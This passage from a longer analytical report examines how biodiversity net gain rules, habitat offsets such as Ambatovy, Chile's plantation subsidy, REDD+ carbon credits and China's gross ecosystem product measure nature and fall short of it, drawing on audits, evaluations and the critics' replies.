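| Bat boxes | 421 | 107 | 25% |
| Woodland-edge seed mixes | 33 | 6 | 18% |
| Invertebrate boxes | 12 | 0 | 0% |

Overall, 53% of the required features were in place, but this figure depends heavily on what is counted. Trees make up about three-quarters of all the promised features, and without them the share falls to 34%. Bird and bat boxes make up more than half of the rest, and leaving them out too raises the share to about 44%. Each calculation gives a nest box the same weight as a meadow, so none of them measures how much of the promised biodiversity is missing. Chapman and colleagues state that they measured compliance, not ecological value. The University of Sheffield's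 *New housing developments failing to protect wildlife* reports that individual estates scored between 0 and 95%, and that an estate could score well because its developer had promised little.

The researchers also could not always tell whether a developer had failed to create something or a contractor had later ruined it. On some estates, contractors were mowing areas of planned wildflower grassland every two weeks, like ordinary lawns. After enough mowing, it is hard to tell whether a meadow was ever sown. The audit counts both cases as missing, which is reasonable for measuring what wildlife gets, but it means developers are not to blame for every gap.

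The researchers did not choose estates at random. They picked authorities that published good records, and left out estates where the developer had promised almost nothing. Wild Justice, a campaign group, commissioned the report after learning of the team's findings. That is a reason for some caution about the grassland results, because the researchers had to judge whether the right plants were growing. It matters much less for bird boxes, since they only had to check whether the boxes were there. Results varied little between authorities or types of developer, so the problem probably extends beyond these five authorities.

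### Enforcement under the new rule

All 42 estates received their first permission between 2012 and 2020, before net gain became mandatory, and the researchers did not assess any net gain calculations. The audit is therefore evidence about how well councils enforce planning conditions in general.

The new rule is stricter on paper. Defra's *Biodiversity Net Gain* (2026), a consultation paper on brownfield housing, explains that developers must secure off-site gains and significant on-site gains for 30 years through legal agreements, conservation covenants or planning conditions. But legally binding conditions also required the hedges and bat boxes, and half of these features did not appear or did not last. Tait told the university that the enforcement system urgently needs more resources. Chapman and colleagues expect similar failures with many of the smaller on-site features under net gain,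 because the same requirements apply to them, though there are plans to monitor some offsets more closely. This matters because developers are likely to provide most of the habitat on their own sites.

Little housing had been built under the new rule by the summer of 2024, and the researchers planned to audit estates built under it later. It is unclear how closely councils will monitor small sites. In the comments on Defra's *Biodiversity Net Gain* (2026), a blog post about the latest changes, a developer with two houses under construction asked whether the council would monitor and enforce a 30-year habitat plan. Defra replied that the developer should deliver the requirements but did not say whether anyone would check.

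The 10% margin leaves little room for failure. A developer who destroys 10 units has to supply 11, so if more than one of those 11 never appears, the promised gain becomes a loss. The metric's risk multipliers don't account for the possibility that nobody sows a meadow that would be easy to grow.

### Sites under 0.2 hectares

On 6 August 2026 the government exempted all sites of up to 0.2 hectares, unless the development harms priority habitat on the site. It originally consulted on a limit of 0.1 hectares, according to CIAT, the professional body for architectural technologists. A site's area includes everything inside the boundary on the planning application, even existing tarmac. The change applies only to new applications, so developers with older permissions still have to deliver the net gain required of them.

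The same regulations exempt temporary developments lasting up to five years. Birketts' *New BNG Exemptions to apply from 6 August 2026* (2026) notes that a developer cannot use this exemption for a series of permissions that together last more than five years. For minor developments still subject to the rule, developers can now buy off-site units without first trying to create habitat on the site.

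Defra says the changes reduce the burden on small developers and councils, and let everyone concentrate on larger developments, which do the most damage. Exempt developers must still follow other environmental protections, and councils should still refuse permission where a developer cannot avoid or adequately compensate for significant harm. The Wildlife Trusts doubt that the burden was that heavy. They cite an analysis by Joe's Blooms, a supplier of net gain software, which found that compensation for small sites consistently cost less than £2,000 and that no issues were reported in 98.2% of cases. However, applicants who chose to use such software may have had an easier time than others.

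The official evidence for the exemption was weak. Defra laid the regulations before Parliament on 13 July, while the Regulatory Policy Committee, which independently reviews such evidence, was still examining the impact assessment (Regulatory Policy Committee, *RPC statement*, 2026). The committee later gave the assessment its lowest rating, "not fit for purpose", according to CIEEM's *New BNG exemptions come into force amid mounting criticism of evidence base* (2026). Defra had not explained why the balance between environmental and business impacts had changed since the rule began, or evaluated how the original policy worked on small sites. The committee judged only the case Defra made, and a better one might exist.

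Bristol Tree Forum's *Small sites, big losses* (2026) offers some of the missing evidence. The group, which campaigns for trees, collected 505 biodiversity gain plans from 59 planning authorities. It could read 320 of the metric calculations, and 305 of those gave a usable site area.

| | 0.2 hectares or less | Over 0.2 hectares |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 151 | 154 |
| Area units before development | 48.79 | 506.88 |
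| On-site area units after development | 48.67 | 512.82 |
| Tree canopy as a share of site area | 20.5% | 6.3% |

Half of the sites fall below the new limit, but they held only about 9% of the units, which supports the government's argument that larger developments matter more. The small sites had denser tree cover, although more than 80% of the tree canopy in the sample was on the larger sites. Ordinary trees do not count as priority habitat, so a developer on a small plot can fell a mature lime without replacing it, unless a tree preservation order or local policy protects it.

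The unit totals after development exclude hedgerows, watercourses and units developers bought elsewhere, so they do not show that developers missed the 10% target. The sample also covers only developers who did the calculation and whose plans the group could obtain and read. The group's data support the claim that the exemption removes about half of the sites previously inside the system, but not its broader claim that half of all development sites now fall outside it.

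If 86% of applications already claimed an exemption, as in the first year, and half of the other 14% now qualify for one, about 93% are exempt. CIEEM's *Biodiversity Net Gain Exemptions* (2026), a joint letter to the environment secretary, also warned that more than 90% would avoid the rule if the government kept the de minimis exemption alongside the new one, as it has so far. The share of habitat that is exempt could be much lower than 93%, because the newly exempt sites are small. That share depends mainly on how many of the large sites that claim de minimis have habitat worth measuring.

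The Wildlife Trusts want to keep the area limit and abolish the de minimis exemption. An area limit is easier to check because a council can measure a boundary on a map. The owner of a slightly larger plot may still be tempted to draw the boundary more tightly, but a developer with a five-hectare field could not qualify under the limit by declaring that the field has no wildlife.

The government has extended the rule to one group of developments, nationally significant infrastructure projects. They must deliver a gain of at least 10% if their developers apply for consent on or after 2 November 2026, according to Defra's guidance, *Biodiversity net gain* (2026). This fits the government's stated aim of concentrating on large developments.

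### Limits on local targets

Several councils already require a gain of 20%. In August 2026 the government told councils, in its new national planning policy, not to set targets above 10% in their local plans or give weight to the extra amount when deciding applications. Defra's consultation paper describes the policy's wider purpose as clearer rules and faster, simpler local plans. A uniform target would serve that purpose because builders would face the same requirement in every district.

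The Lifescape Project threatened legal action in September, arguing that Parliament had set 10% as a minimum and that ministers could not use policy to make it a maximum. According to Lifescape's *Lifescape secures significant clarifications from the Government*, the government accepted in its reply of 14 October that its policy cannot amend the law, that councils decide how much weight to give a local target, and that a local plan can outweigh national policy where a planning inspector has found that local evidence justifies it.

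The government did not withdraw or reword the policy, and Lifescape said in November that it did not intend to seek a full judicial review. Councils can still ask for more than 10%, but they must justify departing from national policy. Lifescape fears that the wording will mislead some councils into thinking they cannot, and is commissioning a legal opinion for them to rely on.

### The brownfield exemption

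In the Budget of 28 October 2026, the government announced an exemption for housing on brownfield (previously developed) sites of up to 1.5 hectares. The exemption still needs regulations to take effect. Two days later, in *Bad news for bumblebees in the Budget* for the Bumblebee Conservation Trust, Franklin (2026) described it as a change that could still happen and urged ministers to reconsider.

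The government wants more homes on brownfield land, where developers often have to demolish buildings, clean up contamination and build on cramped sites. In its consultation paper, it argues that compensating for habitat adds to these costs and can make greenfield sites more attractive. It also acknowledges that some brownfield sites have as much biodiversity value as comparable greenfield ones, and that some of the proposed size limits would probably substantially affect nature and the market for units. Many larger brownfield developments already deliver a net gain of more than 10% on site.

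RSPB's *UK Government weakens biodiversity rules in favour of developers* (2026) gives the example of Canvey Wick, a former oil refinery with 3,200 species. The bird charity says the exemption will apply whatever a site's value to nature. The consultation paper had promised that it would not apply where a development affects priority habitat, so the risk to valuable sites depends largely on whether the regulations keep that condition. Critics also object that brownfield land is more common in deprived areas. CIEEM cites *The Green Gap*, a study it helped to fund, which found that the exemption would disproportionately affect disadvantaged communities that already have the poorest access to nature.

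The exemption would change a builder's choice of site. Suppose one hectare of former factory land has grown over with mixed scrub in moderate condition, worth 8 units, while a hectare of cereals nearby is worth 2. Under the current rule, a builder owes 8.8 units for clearing the whole hectare of scrub and 2.2 for clearing the cereals, so the builder has a reason to choose the field. Under the exemption, the builder would owe nothing for the scrub but still owe 2.2 units for the field, although the scrub is worth four times as much by the government's own score. Protecting priority habitat would not change this, because mixed scrub is not on the list. The government may have good reasons to prefer the factory site, such as putting homes near existing transport, but the metric would no longer give the builder any reason to spare the scrub.

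## Offsets that met their target: the Ambatovy mine and the wider record

The strongest evidence that an offset can make up for the damage a project causes comes from Ambatovy, a nickel and cobalt mine in the rainforest of eastern Madagascar. The mine destroyed or badly degraded 2,064 hectares of natural forest. To compensate, its owners committed to preventing an equal amount of clearing at four other forest sites. This was an averted-loss offset, the kind that achieved little in Australia. Devenish, Desbureaux and colleagues (2022), in *On track to achieve no net loss of forest*, estimated that by January 2020 the offset had saved 79% as much forest as the mine destroyed, and that it would make up for the full loss by the end of 2021.

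### Estimating the clearing that did not happen

The four sites cover 28,740 hectares, about 14 times the area the mine destroyed. The main threat to them was shifting agriculture, in which farmers clear a small plot, grow crops for a few years and move on. The company and its partner organisations set up community associations to manage the forest, helped them enforce limits on its use and promoted other ways to earn a living.

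To estimate the effect, Devenish and colleagues sampled 30-metre squares of forest on satellite maps. They matched squares inside each offset with squares elsewhere in the same former province that had a similar slope, elevation and distance from a main road, the forest edge and earlier clearing. They excluded land within 10 kilometres of an offset because farmers might have moved there. For each site, they compared the change in clearing after protection began with the change on the matched land. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally. It assumes that clearing would have followed the same trend in both places without protection, so the researchers checked whether the trends had matched before protection began.

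| Site | Effect on annual clearing (95% interval) | Forest saved by January 2020 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ankerana | −96% (−98 to −89) | 1,922 ha (669 to 5,260) |
| Conservation Zone, beside the mine | −66% (−84 to −27) | 26 ha (5 to 71) |
| Torotorofotsy | Not significant (−41 to +510) | None detected |
| Analamay-Mantadia corridor | No separate estimate, because earlier trends differed | No separate estimate |
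| All four, in one pooled model | −58% (−73 to −37) | 1,644 ha (674 to 3,122) |

Nearly all the detectable benefit came from Ankerana. The pooled estimate is the more cautious of the two because it includes the sites where protection made no clear difference. Its interval runs from 33% to 151% of the forest the mine destroyed. The 2021 date is a projection that assumes the sites kept saving 265 hectares a year, their average since 2014. Across the interval, the projected date ranges from 2018 to 2033.

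Matching involves many arbitrary choices, such as how to measure similarity and how close a match must be. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with 116 other combinations of choices. The overall reduction held in 106 of them, and none showed a significant increase in clearing. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a lucky choice of model, but all the versions could share a flaw if the data lacked something important.

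The company had also assumed lower rates of background clearing than the researchers later estimated. Australian schemes erred in the other direction.

### What the hectares leave out

The forest still shrank. The pooled figures imply that farmers cleared about 1,200 hectares at the offset sites and would have cleared about 2,800 without protection. Including the mine, the total loss is more than 3,200 hectares. Even once the avoided clearing equals the forest lost to the mine, the project achieves no net loss only relative to a predicted decline.

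Forest area is also a rough proxy for what lives there. The satellite maps do not show hunting, selective logging or small-scale mining. Many Malagasy species have very small ranges, so a mine could wipe one out even if the mine's owners saved every hectare they promised. The company caught and moved priority species before clearing, and its surveys rated Ankerana's forest as more important for conservation than the forest at the mine. But Devenish and colleagues could not measure what happened to any species.

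They found no significant change in clearing within 10 kilometres of the offsets, which is some evidence that farmers had not started clearing land nearby instead. The check would have missed farmers who went further. The mine may also have caused clearing indirectly, because it employs about 9,000 people, many of whom moved to the area and need food and charcoal. The 2,064 hectares do not include any such clearing. Extra clearing on the comparison land would also make the offsets look more effective, so the mine could have received credit for protecting forest from a threat it had helped to create.

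Earlier research in four communities near Ankerana and the Conservation Zone found that residents did not think the help they received made up for losing access to the forest. The help often failed to reach those who had lost most, and the new sources of income took time to bring in money, while the restrictions applied at once. Devenish and colleagues suggest that strict enforcement may explain why Ankerana did so well. If so, the restrictions that produced most of the saved hectares also caused much of the hardship, which does not count towards the target.

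The company expects to leave between 2040 and 2050. Madagascar's protected areas are chronically short of money, so clearing could resume at the offsets while the mine site is still bare.

### Why it may have worked there

Devenish and colleagues had no direct evidence on why these offsets did better than most conservation projects. They suggest that it helped to have a measurable target and a company rich enough to meet it. In their evaluation of Victoria's offsets, zu Ermgassen and colleagues warn against expecting the same results from national schemes. Ambatovy was a single, well-funded project, and large international lenders had made such safeguards a condition of finance. The project also calculated losses and gains by a method designed for the local forest. National schemes apply one simplified method to many kinds of habitat, and governments usually also want them to speed up planning.

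The background rate of clearing probably mattered most. Bangor University's *Controversial policy to reconcile mining and biodiversity conservation demonstrates success* acknowledges that the approach makes sense only where deforestation is already under way. If the four sites had been in New South Wales, where the actual rate of loss was 0.13% a year, perfect protection would have saved only about 37 hectares in the first year. The company would have needed almost 60 years to make up for the mine.

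Ambatovy is also far from typical. It had some of the strongest conservation commitments among 29 large mines in forests, and its offsets reduced deforestation more effectively than 97% of 136 other conservation projects and policies. Its record shows what a determined company can achieve under favourable conditions, but it is weak evidence of how often offsets succeed.

### Counting successes

The usual reference for an overall success rate is a 2019 review by zu Ermgassen, Baker and colleagues, *The ecological outcomes of biodiversity offsets under "no net loss" policies*. They searched 15,715 articles and found only 32 reports of observed outcomes, from five countries. The reports contained 48 assessments of a policy or an individual offset. Of these, 17 showed no net loss, 15 showed a net loss, and 8 gave different results for different measures. The reviewers could not judge the other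 8, which covered only whether sites met regulatory standards. The success rate is therefore 35% of all assessments, or 43% of the 40 that could be judged.

All but one of the successes concerned wetlands. About two-thirds of the world's offsets are in forests, but only four studies covered forests or forest species, and none found success. None of the six studies of averted-loss offsets found success either. These two findings overlap, because most of the forest studies concerned averted loss, and all of them came from Australia. Ambatovy, which researchers evaluated later, is an exception to both.

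The success rate depends heavily on a few sources and on how success was measured. One Canadian study of fish habitat supplied 16 of the 48 assessments and 6 of the 17 successes. All seven successful programmes (groups of offsets under one policy) succeeded when measured by area. For individual offsets, the reviewers multiplied the density of plants or animals by the relative size of the site. A replacement stream with half as many insects per square metre would pass if it were twice as large. That is reasonable if the aim is to keep the same number of insects, but it favours large offsets. Of the 11 offsets larger than the damaged site, 7 succeeded on every measure, compared with 2 of the 12 that were not larger.

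One successful offset was at Sydney Olympic Park, where a development destroyed about a third of a hectare of habitat for a threatened frog and the developer created almost 6.5 hectares in return. The target was no net loss of frogs, rather than of habitat area, and the population met it ten years later. Researchers who studied the offset credited the large replacement area and the use of a simple measure, the number of frogs.

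Many of the other studies had weak designs. Of eight that compared the ecology of individual offsets with damaged or reference sites, only three met the reviewers' standards. Some researchers had visited only once, and others had relied on comparison data at least five years older than the data from the offset. The review also covered only English-language academic literature and about 2% of the known area of offsets. Journals might prefer to publish failures, while companies and governments might not report their own, so the published rate could be too high or too low.

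### The better-designed evaluations

Few researchers have compared offset sites with similar land to estimate what would have happened without the offsets. In 2023, zu Ermgassen and colleagues counted three such evaluations before their own.

| Scheme | What the offsets added | Balance against the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Ambatovy | About 1,644 ha of forest saved | 79% by January 2020 |
| US wetland banks | New wetland, most of it additional | Net loss of area |
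| California's species banks | Slightly less habitat loss, but also less recovery | Unknown |
| Victoria | No detectable gain from averted loss, and weak evidence of regrowth | Unknown, but a net gain is unlikely |

A 2019 evaluation led by the ecologist Laura Sonter found that California's conservation banks for endangered species, which mostly protect existing habitat, prevented the loss of about 60 hectares of natural vegetation from 2001 to 2011. That figure excludes losses to building, which would probably have required compensation anyway. But farmland and developed land returned to natural vegetation much less often inside the banks than on similar land outside. The difference was roughly 1,400 hectares, although that estimate rests on only 192 sampled hectares inside the banks.

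This might mean that banks keep land from recovering, but there are other explanations. Some of the protected species use farmland, such as Swainson's hawk, which hunts over fields. A bank may be right to keep farmland for these species, and natural vegetation is a poor test of whether it helps them. Landowners outside the banks may also have received restoration grants that banks could not claim. If the grants came from a fixed budget, the banks changed where restoration happened without reducing the total. Verner-Crist (2026), in *Inconsistencies and Underperformance in US Biodiversity Offsets Policy*, has since evaluated the banks using 30 years of species monitoring at 36 sites.

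### When the land runs out

An offset policy could also fail even with honest developers and perfect enforcement. Sonter, Simmonds and colleagues (2020), in *Local conditions and policy design*, simulated 18 hypothetical policies in parts of Australia, Brazil, Indonesia and Mozambique. No policy prevented a net loss of native vegetation in any of the four regions.

This result depends partly on the rules the researchers chose. For restoration, developers had to restore two hectares for each one they cleared, and the researchers assumed that half of the restored area would succeed, so restoration could at best break even. Any shortage of land, or any natural regrowth that would have happened anyway, produces a net loss. One restoration policy in Brazil came within 5% of the target for every vegetation type, so a slightly stricter ratio might have been enough there.

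For averted loss, developers had to protect four hectares for each one cleared, which makes up for the clearing only if about a fifth of the vegetation would otherwise have disappeared. The actual threat was lower in all four regions. In Cabo Delgado, Mozambique, some policies would have needed a ratio of more than 60 to 1.

Higher ratios also require more land. In East Kalimantan, Indonesia, mines and oil palm plantations would clear 6,311 square kilometres of forest. Restoring two hectares for each one cleared would take twice the land available. Once the available land runs out, the only way to prevent a net loss is to stop clearing. The policies also covered only some industries, and in three of the four regions they reduced total vegetation loss by less than 10%.

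### Whether offsets deter damage

These studies could miss the main benefit of offsets if the prospect of paying for one persuades developers to leave good habitat alone. Maron, von Hase and colleagues review the evidence for this in *Biodiversity offsets, their effectiveness, and their role in a Nature-Positive future*. In one study, people planning developments used software that showed how much compensation each layout would require. Their final plans were substantially less damaging than their first ones. For these planners, a score for damage was useful because they saw it while they could still change the design.

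There is also evidence that offsets make damage easier to approve. Maron and colleagues report that offsetting quickly became more common than avoidance in parts of Australia and North America. The option to offset gives developers and planners more room to negotiate, so a project that officials would once have rejected may go ahead. A Florida study, like the one in New South Wales, found no sign that introducing offsets changed the rate of damage. The two effects might cancel out, or both might be small. Developers also often drop a damaging plan after an informal conversation with officials, before submitting an application that researchers could count.

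Maron and colleagues conclude that offsets often miss their goal, but they doubt that offsets are unusually ineffective. Most conservation projects have modest effects. Protected areas in Costa Rica, for example, prevented deforestation on about 10% of their land over 37 years. Few of these projects have a specific gain as their target, so their failures are rarely as visible as an offset's. However, a disappointing offset can do harm that a disappointing nature reserve does not, because it may have allowed a developer to destroy habitat that officials would otherwise have protected.

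A greater concern in the review is how little offsets have improved, even though most of the remedies have been known for over a decade. Some governments have learned from earlier mistakes, as England did when it rejected credit for averted loss. But Victoria weakened its goal from net gain to no net loss. Maron and colleagues suggest that developers organise against rules that would make them pay the full cost of their damage, and that governments often give way, a problem that better research can't fix.

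## Putting a value on ecosystem services: plantations, carbon credits and national accounts

Habitat units let a regulator compare one marsh with another, but not with a road or a hospital. To make that comparison, governments put a money value on ecosystem services, which are the benefits people get from nature, such as flood protection, clean water and carbon storage. Money is the broadest of the common units, so it also allows the widest range of trades, including ones where extra timber makes up for a loss of birds.

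### Four ways to price a marsh

Economists value benefits that people already buy and sell, such as fish, at their market price. When a benefit has no market, they can estimate the cost of the damage that nature prevents (avoided cost) or the price of equipment that would do the same job (replacement cost). For things nobody sells, such as the survival of a rare orchid, they survey people on how much they would pay (stated willingness to pay).

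A hypothetical marsh sits above a town where a flood would cause $5 million of damage. The marsh cuts the annual chance of a flood from 10% to 2%, so it prevents an average of $400,000 of damage a year. It also cleans water that a treatment plant would cost $150,000 a year to clean. Its fish sell for $20,000, and 20,000 households say they would each pay $5 a year for the wildlife. The owner then dredges the marsh. The deeper basin holds more fish and cuts the annual chance of a flood to 1%, but a dozen plant species disappear, and households now say they would each pay only $4.

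| Service | Method | Before dredging | After dredging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | Market price | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Flood protection | Avoided cost | $400,000 | $450,000 |
| Clean water | Replacement cost | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Wildlife | Stated willingness to pay | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Total per year | | $670,000 | $720,000 |

The marsh is now valued at $50,000 a year more than before, even though it has lost twelve species. Gains in one row of the table cancel losses in another, as they do in a habitat hectare score, no matter how many services the table includes.

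The wildlife row is also the least reliable. In *Bringing the economics of biodiversity into policy and decision-making*, Groom, Lowe and colleagues (2026) point out that survey answers barely respond to the size of a change, so households might offer the same $5 to save one species or twelve. No one knows exactly how much the other services depend on biodiversity, either. A plant that contributes nothing measurable this year might hold the marsh together in a severe drought.

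Still, leaving the marsh out of the accounts does not protect it. A ministry choosing a road route compares construction costs and travel times, and if nobody has priced the marsh, the ministry in effect treats it as worthless. Groom and colleagues argue that this is why governments spend too little on biodiversity. The American wetland trades support their argument in the case of flooding, because even a rough money value would have counted the protection that downstream residents lost.

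### Chile's plantations

From 1974 to 2012, Chile paid landowners to plant trees under Decree Law 701. The state wanted to reduce erosion and build up a timber industry. It covered 75% of the cost of planting, helped pay for later management and promised not to expropriate the planted land. Several other Latin American countries copied the scheme, and in 2019 Chile was planning to revive it to meet a reforestation pledge under the Paris climate agreement.

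The law restricted subsidies on land that had originally been forest, but officials had little money for enforcement and were lax about it. Some owners cleared native forest, farmed the land for a while and then planted it with subsidised trees. This was an adversarial failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, because the owners cleared the forest to qualify for a payment meant to create forest.

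Between 1986 and 2011, plantation area roughly doubled and native forest shrank by about 13%. Most of this change would have happened anyway, because timber was profitable. A land-use model, fitted to satellite maps at about 100,000 points, separates the subsidy's effect from other causes by simulating the same 25 years without a subsidy, with the subsidy as it operated, and with a subsidy that never paid for planting on native forest.

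| Difference from no subsidy, by 2011 | Subsidy as it operated | Native forest rule fully enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Plantations | +42,000 ha | +29,000 ha |
| Native forest | −12,000 ha | −2,000 ha |
| Carbon in vegetation above ground | −46,000 tonnes (±87,000) | +573,000 tonnes (±84,000) |
| Index of species richness | −0.0016 | −0.0004 |

The subsidy increased tree cover by about 29,000 hectares, after subtracting the native forest it destroyed, but had no detectable effect on the amount of stored carbon. In the wet south, native rainforest holds about 146 tonnes of carbon per hectare above ground, while a nearby plantation averages 37 tonnes over its cycle of growth and felling. Farther north, where the native forest is drier, intensively managed plantations can hold more carbon than the forest. The same payment could therefore raise or lower carbon storage depending on where a landowner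 planted.

Biodiversity declined because a native forest site has 14 to 41% more plant species than a comparable plantation. The effect was small, about 4% of the decline that habitat loss caused over the period. The index is an average across the landscape, so it cannot show whether any particular species disappeared.

This happened because the state paid for each hectare of plantation, whatever the plantation replaced, and did not enforce the rule that would have excluded native forest. Enforcement alone would have prevented most of the forest loss and turned the carbon result into a clear gain, even with fewer hectares planted. Some loss would have remained, because the rule protected only existing forest, and some plantations replaced scrub and poor farmland where native forest would otherwise have grown back.

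The subsidy was also expensive. Chile paid about $408 million for 912,000 hectares of planting in these years, but only about 42,000 hectares of plantation were additional. Each additional hectare therefore cost more than 20 times the average payment per hectare.

These estimates are limited because the model lacks records of which owners received money, so it treats the subsidy like any other increase in forestry profits. It also starts twelve years after the scheme began and leaves out the state's other support for the timber industry, which may have caused more planting than the subsidy did.

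### Credits for forests that might have fallen

Chile paid for trees as a proxy for the services they provide. A carbon credit represents a service more directly, because each credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide removed from the atmosphere or kept out of it. But it is not necessarily a good proxy for anything else. Miles and colleagues report criticism that credits for short-term carbon uptake encourage monocultures of fast-growing non-native trees, although diverse native forests store more carbon in the long run.

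Many forest credits come from projects that protect existing tropical forest under REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation). These credits work like averted-loss offsets. A project earns them for the difference between the forest loss its developer forecast, called the baseline, and the actual loss.

West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, checked the baselines of 27 projects in six countries. For each project site, they built a synthetic control, a weighted combination of unprotected areas whose forest loss had tracked the site's before the project began, and compared forest loss in the two afterwards. Of the 26 sites with acceptable controls, six showed some evidence of reduced deforestation. Forecasts and results differed greatly in every region for which the researchers estimated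 an average.

| Projects in | Average forecast loss without the project | Average reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | 3,661 ha a year | 686 ha a year (p = 0.10) |
| Colombia | 2,550 ha a year | 49 ha a year (not significant) |
| DR Congo, Tanzania and Zambia | 2,700 ha a year | 412 ha a year (not significant) |

Choosing the controls differently nearly doubled the estimate for Peru, to 1,269 hectares a year. The new estimate was statistically significant but still about a third of the forecast.

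Eighteen projects had published enough data for West and colleagues to calculate credits. By their own forecasts, these projects could have generated 89 million credits by 2020. When the researchers replaced the forecasts with the loss observed in the controls, 5.5 million remained, or about 6%. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their emissions.

West and colleagues give three possible reasons for the inflated baselines. Developers may have extrapolated from alarming past trends in good faith. The rules fixed most baselines for ten years, so a forecast could stay in force long after conditions had changed. Some developers may have exaggerated on purpose to sell more credits. West and colleagues could not tell how much each reason contributed.

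### The critics' reply

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, called on West and colleagues to retract or heavily revise their paper. Several of the critics worked for the company Space Intelligence, and one sat on an advisory group at Verra, which certified the projects. Their objections are specific enough to judge on their merits.

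They argue that the global satellite data miss much deforestation and also report some that never happened. If both kinds of error are equally common inside and outside a project, then

measured difference = true difference × (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Errors in the satellite data could hide most of a project's benefit in dry forest, but only about a sixth of it in rainforest. In one study of drier African forests, the satellites detected 19% of deforestation and wrongly flagged 8% of stable forest. A project that prevented 100 hectares of clearing there would appear to have prevented 11 (19 minus 8). In wet tropical forest, the data's producers report rates of 83% and 0.2%, so the same project would appear to have prevented about 83.

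Some of the controls were also poor matches. For one rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of Congo, three of the four control areas were mostly savanna. The whole project area lay inside a logging concession, which the project was meant to keep inactive, but none of the control land lay inside one. When Mitchard and colleagues removed one filter from the method for choosing controls, the results for seven sites reversed. One Colombian project went from saving 7,000 hectares to losing 2,500 hectares more than its control.

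This is a serious problem for judging a single project, but it weakens the overall finding less. Mitchard and colleagues also identified two calculation errors. Correcting them raises the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%, which they concede is still far from 100%.

Later studies using other methods also found too many credits. iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre, reports that Tang and colleagues (2025) studied 52 projects and estimated that avoided deforestation backed about 13% of tradable credits. The problem extends beyond forests. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025), a review of reviews, cites an analysis of nearly a billion tonnes of credits of many types, which found that fewer than 16% represented real reductions.

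*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 REDD+ projects. West and other evaluators were among its authors, so it was not independent of the earlier work. Deforestation fell relative to controls in 36 projects, but the reduction was statistically significant in only 12. In total, the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95% interval: 5.4 to 26.5). Much of the excess came from the nine largest projects, without which the ratio is about 4. Three projects saved more forest than they claimed.

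Swinfield and colleagues also tested the objection about satellites. A European dataset showed slightly more deforestation inside the projects than the developers' own maps did, with a median of 0.26% a year against 0.17%. This is good evidence that global data do not always miss deforestation, but it does not fully answer Mitchard and colleagues, because West and colleagues had used a different dataset. Evaluations using the European data answer the objection better, because they also found too many credits.

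Another defence of the projects is that developers know about local threats that researchers cannot see from space, such as a land dispute or a new settlement. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* (2026), Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues calculated how strong such a hidden threat would have to be to explain the over-crediting. The most influential factor they could measure was how easily people can reach a forest. Even if a hidden factor were equally influential, the claims of 13 of 23 projects would still be above the estimates. If it were three times as influential, this would be true of only six projects, but nobody has identified a factor that strong.

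### Who chooses the baseline

The comparison areas that developers chose partly explain the excess. One Peruvian project based its forecast on land just outside its boundary. Travel time to the nearest healthcare, a common measure of remoteness, averaged 25.5 hours within the project but only 13.8 hours on the comparison land, which had already lost more of its forest. Swinfield and colleagues found the same bias across the 17 projects that had published maps. The developers' forecasting models probably added even more to the excess, though the researchers could only roughly separate the two effects.

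Developers could also choose among several approved methods, so they could follow every rule and still pick the calculation that paid best. For most projects, another approved method or a different setting would have given a more credible number. The certification bodies also earned more when they issued more credits.

The carbon credit market eventually reacted, and its value has fallen to about a quarter of its 2022 peak of $2 billion, according to the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*. Buyers could not easily tell good projects from bad ones, so the fall also cut the income of projects that really were protecting forest.

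Verra announced in November 2023 that it would take over setting baselines. Calyx Global, a firm that rates carbon credits, explains the new method in *VM0048 after two years* (2026). Independent data providers estimate future deforestation for a whole country or state and map where it is most likely. Each project receives a share of that fixed total, so a developer can no longer inflate a forecast on its own. Baselines last six years instead of ten. In a preliminary analysis of 15 Brazilian projects, Calyx Global found that they would earn about 40% fewer credits on average.

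Developers still choose the estimate of carbon per hectare and measure deforestation in their own projects. They also had some control over when the new rules applied. A project had to switch at its first verification after its region's map had been available for six months, and developers requested verification for several projects before that deadline. Of nine projects seeking verification in Peru and three Brazilian states, Calyx Global expected only three to use the new maps. Some of the other six may have been unable to wait, but the transition rules gave developers with the most inflated baselines the strongest reason to seek verification early.

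The new forecasts still rely on past deforestation. Swinfield and colleagues warn that governments might enrol a region when they expect its deforestation to fall anyway, or that people might clear more forest beforehand to raise the average. They recommend issuing credits only after comparing a project with similar unprotected land over the same period. That would remove the need for a forecast, though West and colleagues note that someone could still degrade the comparison land to make a project look better. The choice of method now matters for governments as well as companies, because Verra approved its first government-led programme in June 2026, according to Carbon Pulse's *Verra approves first jurisdictional and nested REDD+ carbon programme* (2026).

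### Gross ecosystem product in China

China has extended valuation from single services to whole regions. Gross ecosystem product, or GEP, is meant to sit beside gross domestic product (GDP). Statisticians estimate the quantity of each service that a county's or province's ecosystems supply in a year, multiply it by a price and add up the results:

GEP = (quantity of service 1 × its price) + (quantity of service 2 × its price) + ...

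The services include goods such as fish and timber, regulating services such as flood control and carbon storage, and cultural services such as tourism. The prices come from the methods in the marsh example. In 2021 the central authorities called for including GEP in performance assessments of provincial party committees and governments.

The argument for this is strong, because GEP records ecosystem losses that GDP leaves out. An official whose career depends on GDP has good reason to replace a marsh with a factory, since the factory adds to GDP and losing the marsh does not reduce it.

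Officials can also raise GEP without improving the ecosystem. If the number of houses below the marsh doubles, the damage the marsh prevents roughly doubles too, and GEP rises even though the marsh hasn't changed. Holding prices constant from year to year removes the effect of inflation but not of the extra houses. A cable car that brings more tourists to a mountain can raise the total for cultural services while disturbing the animals that live there.

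### A price that starts from a target

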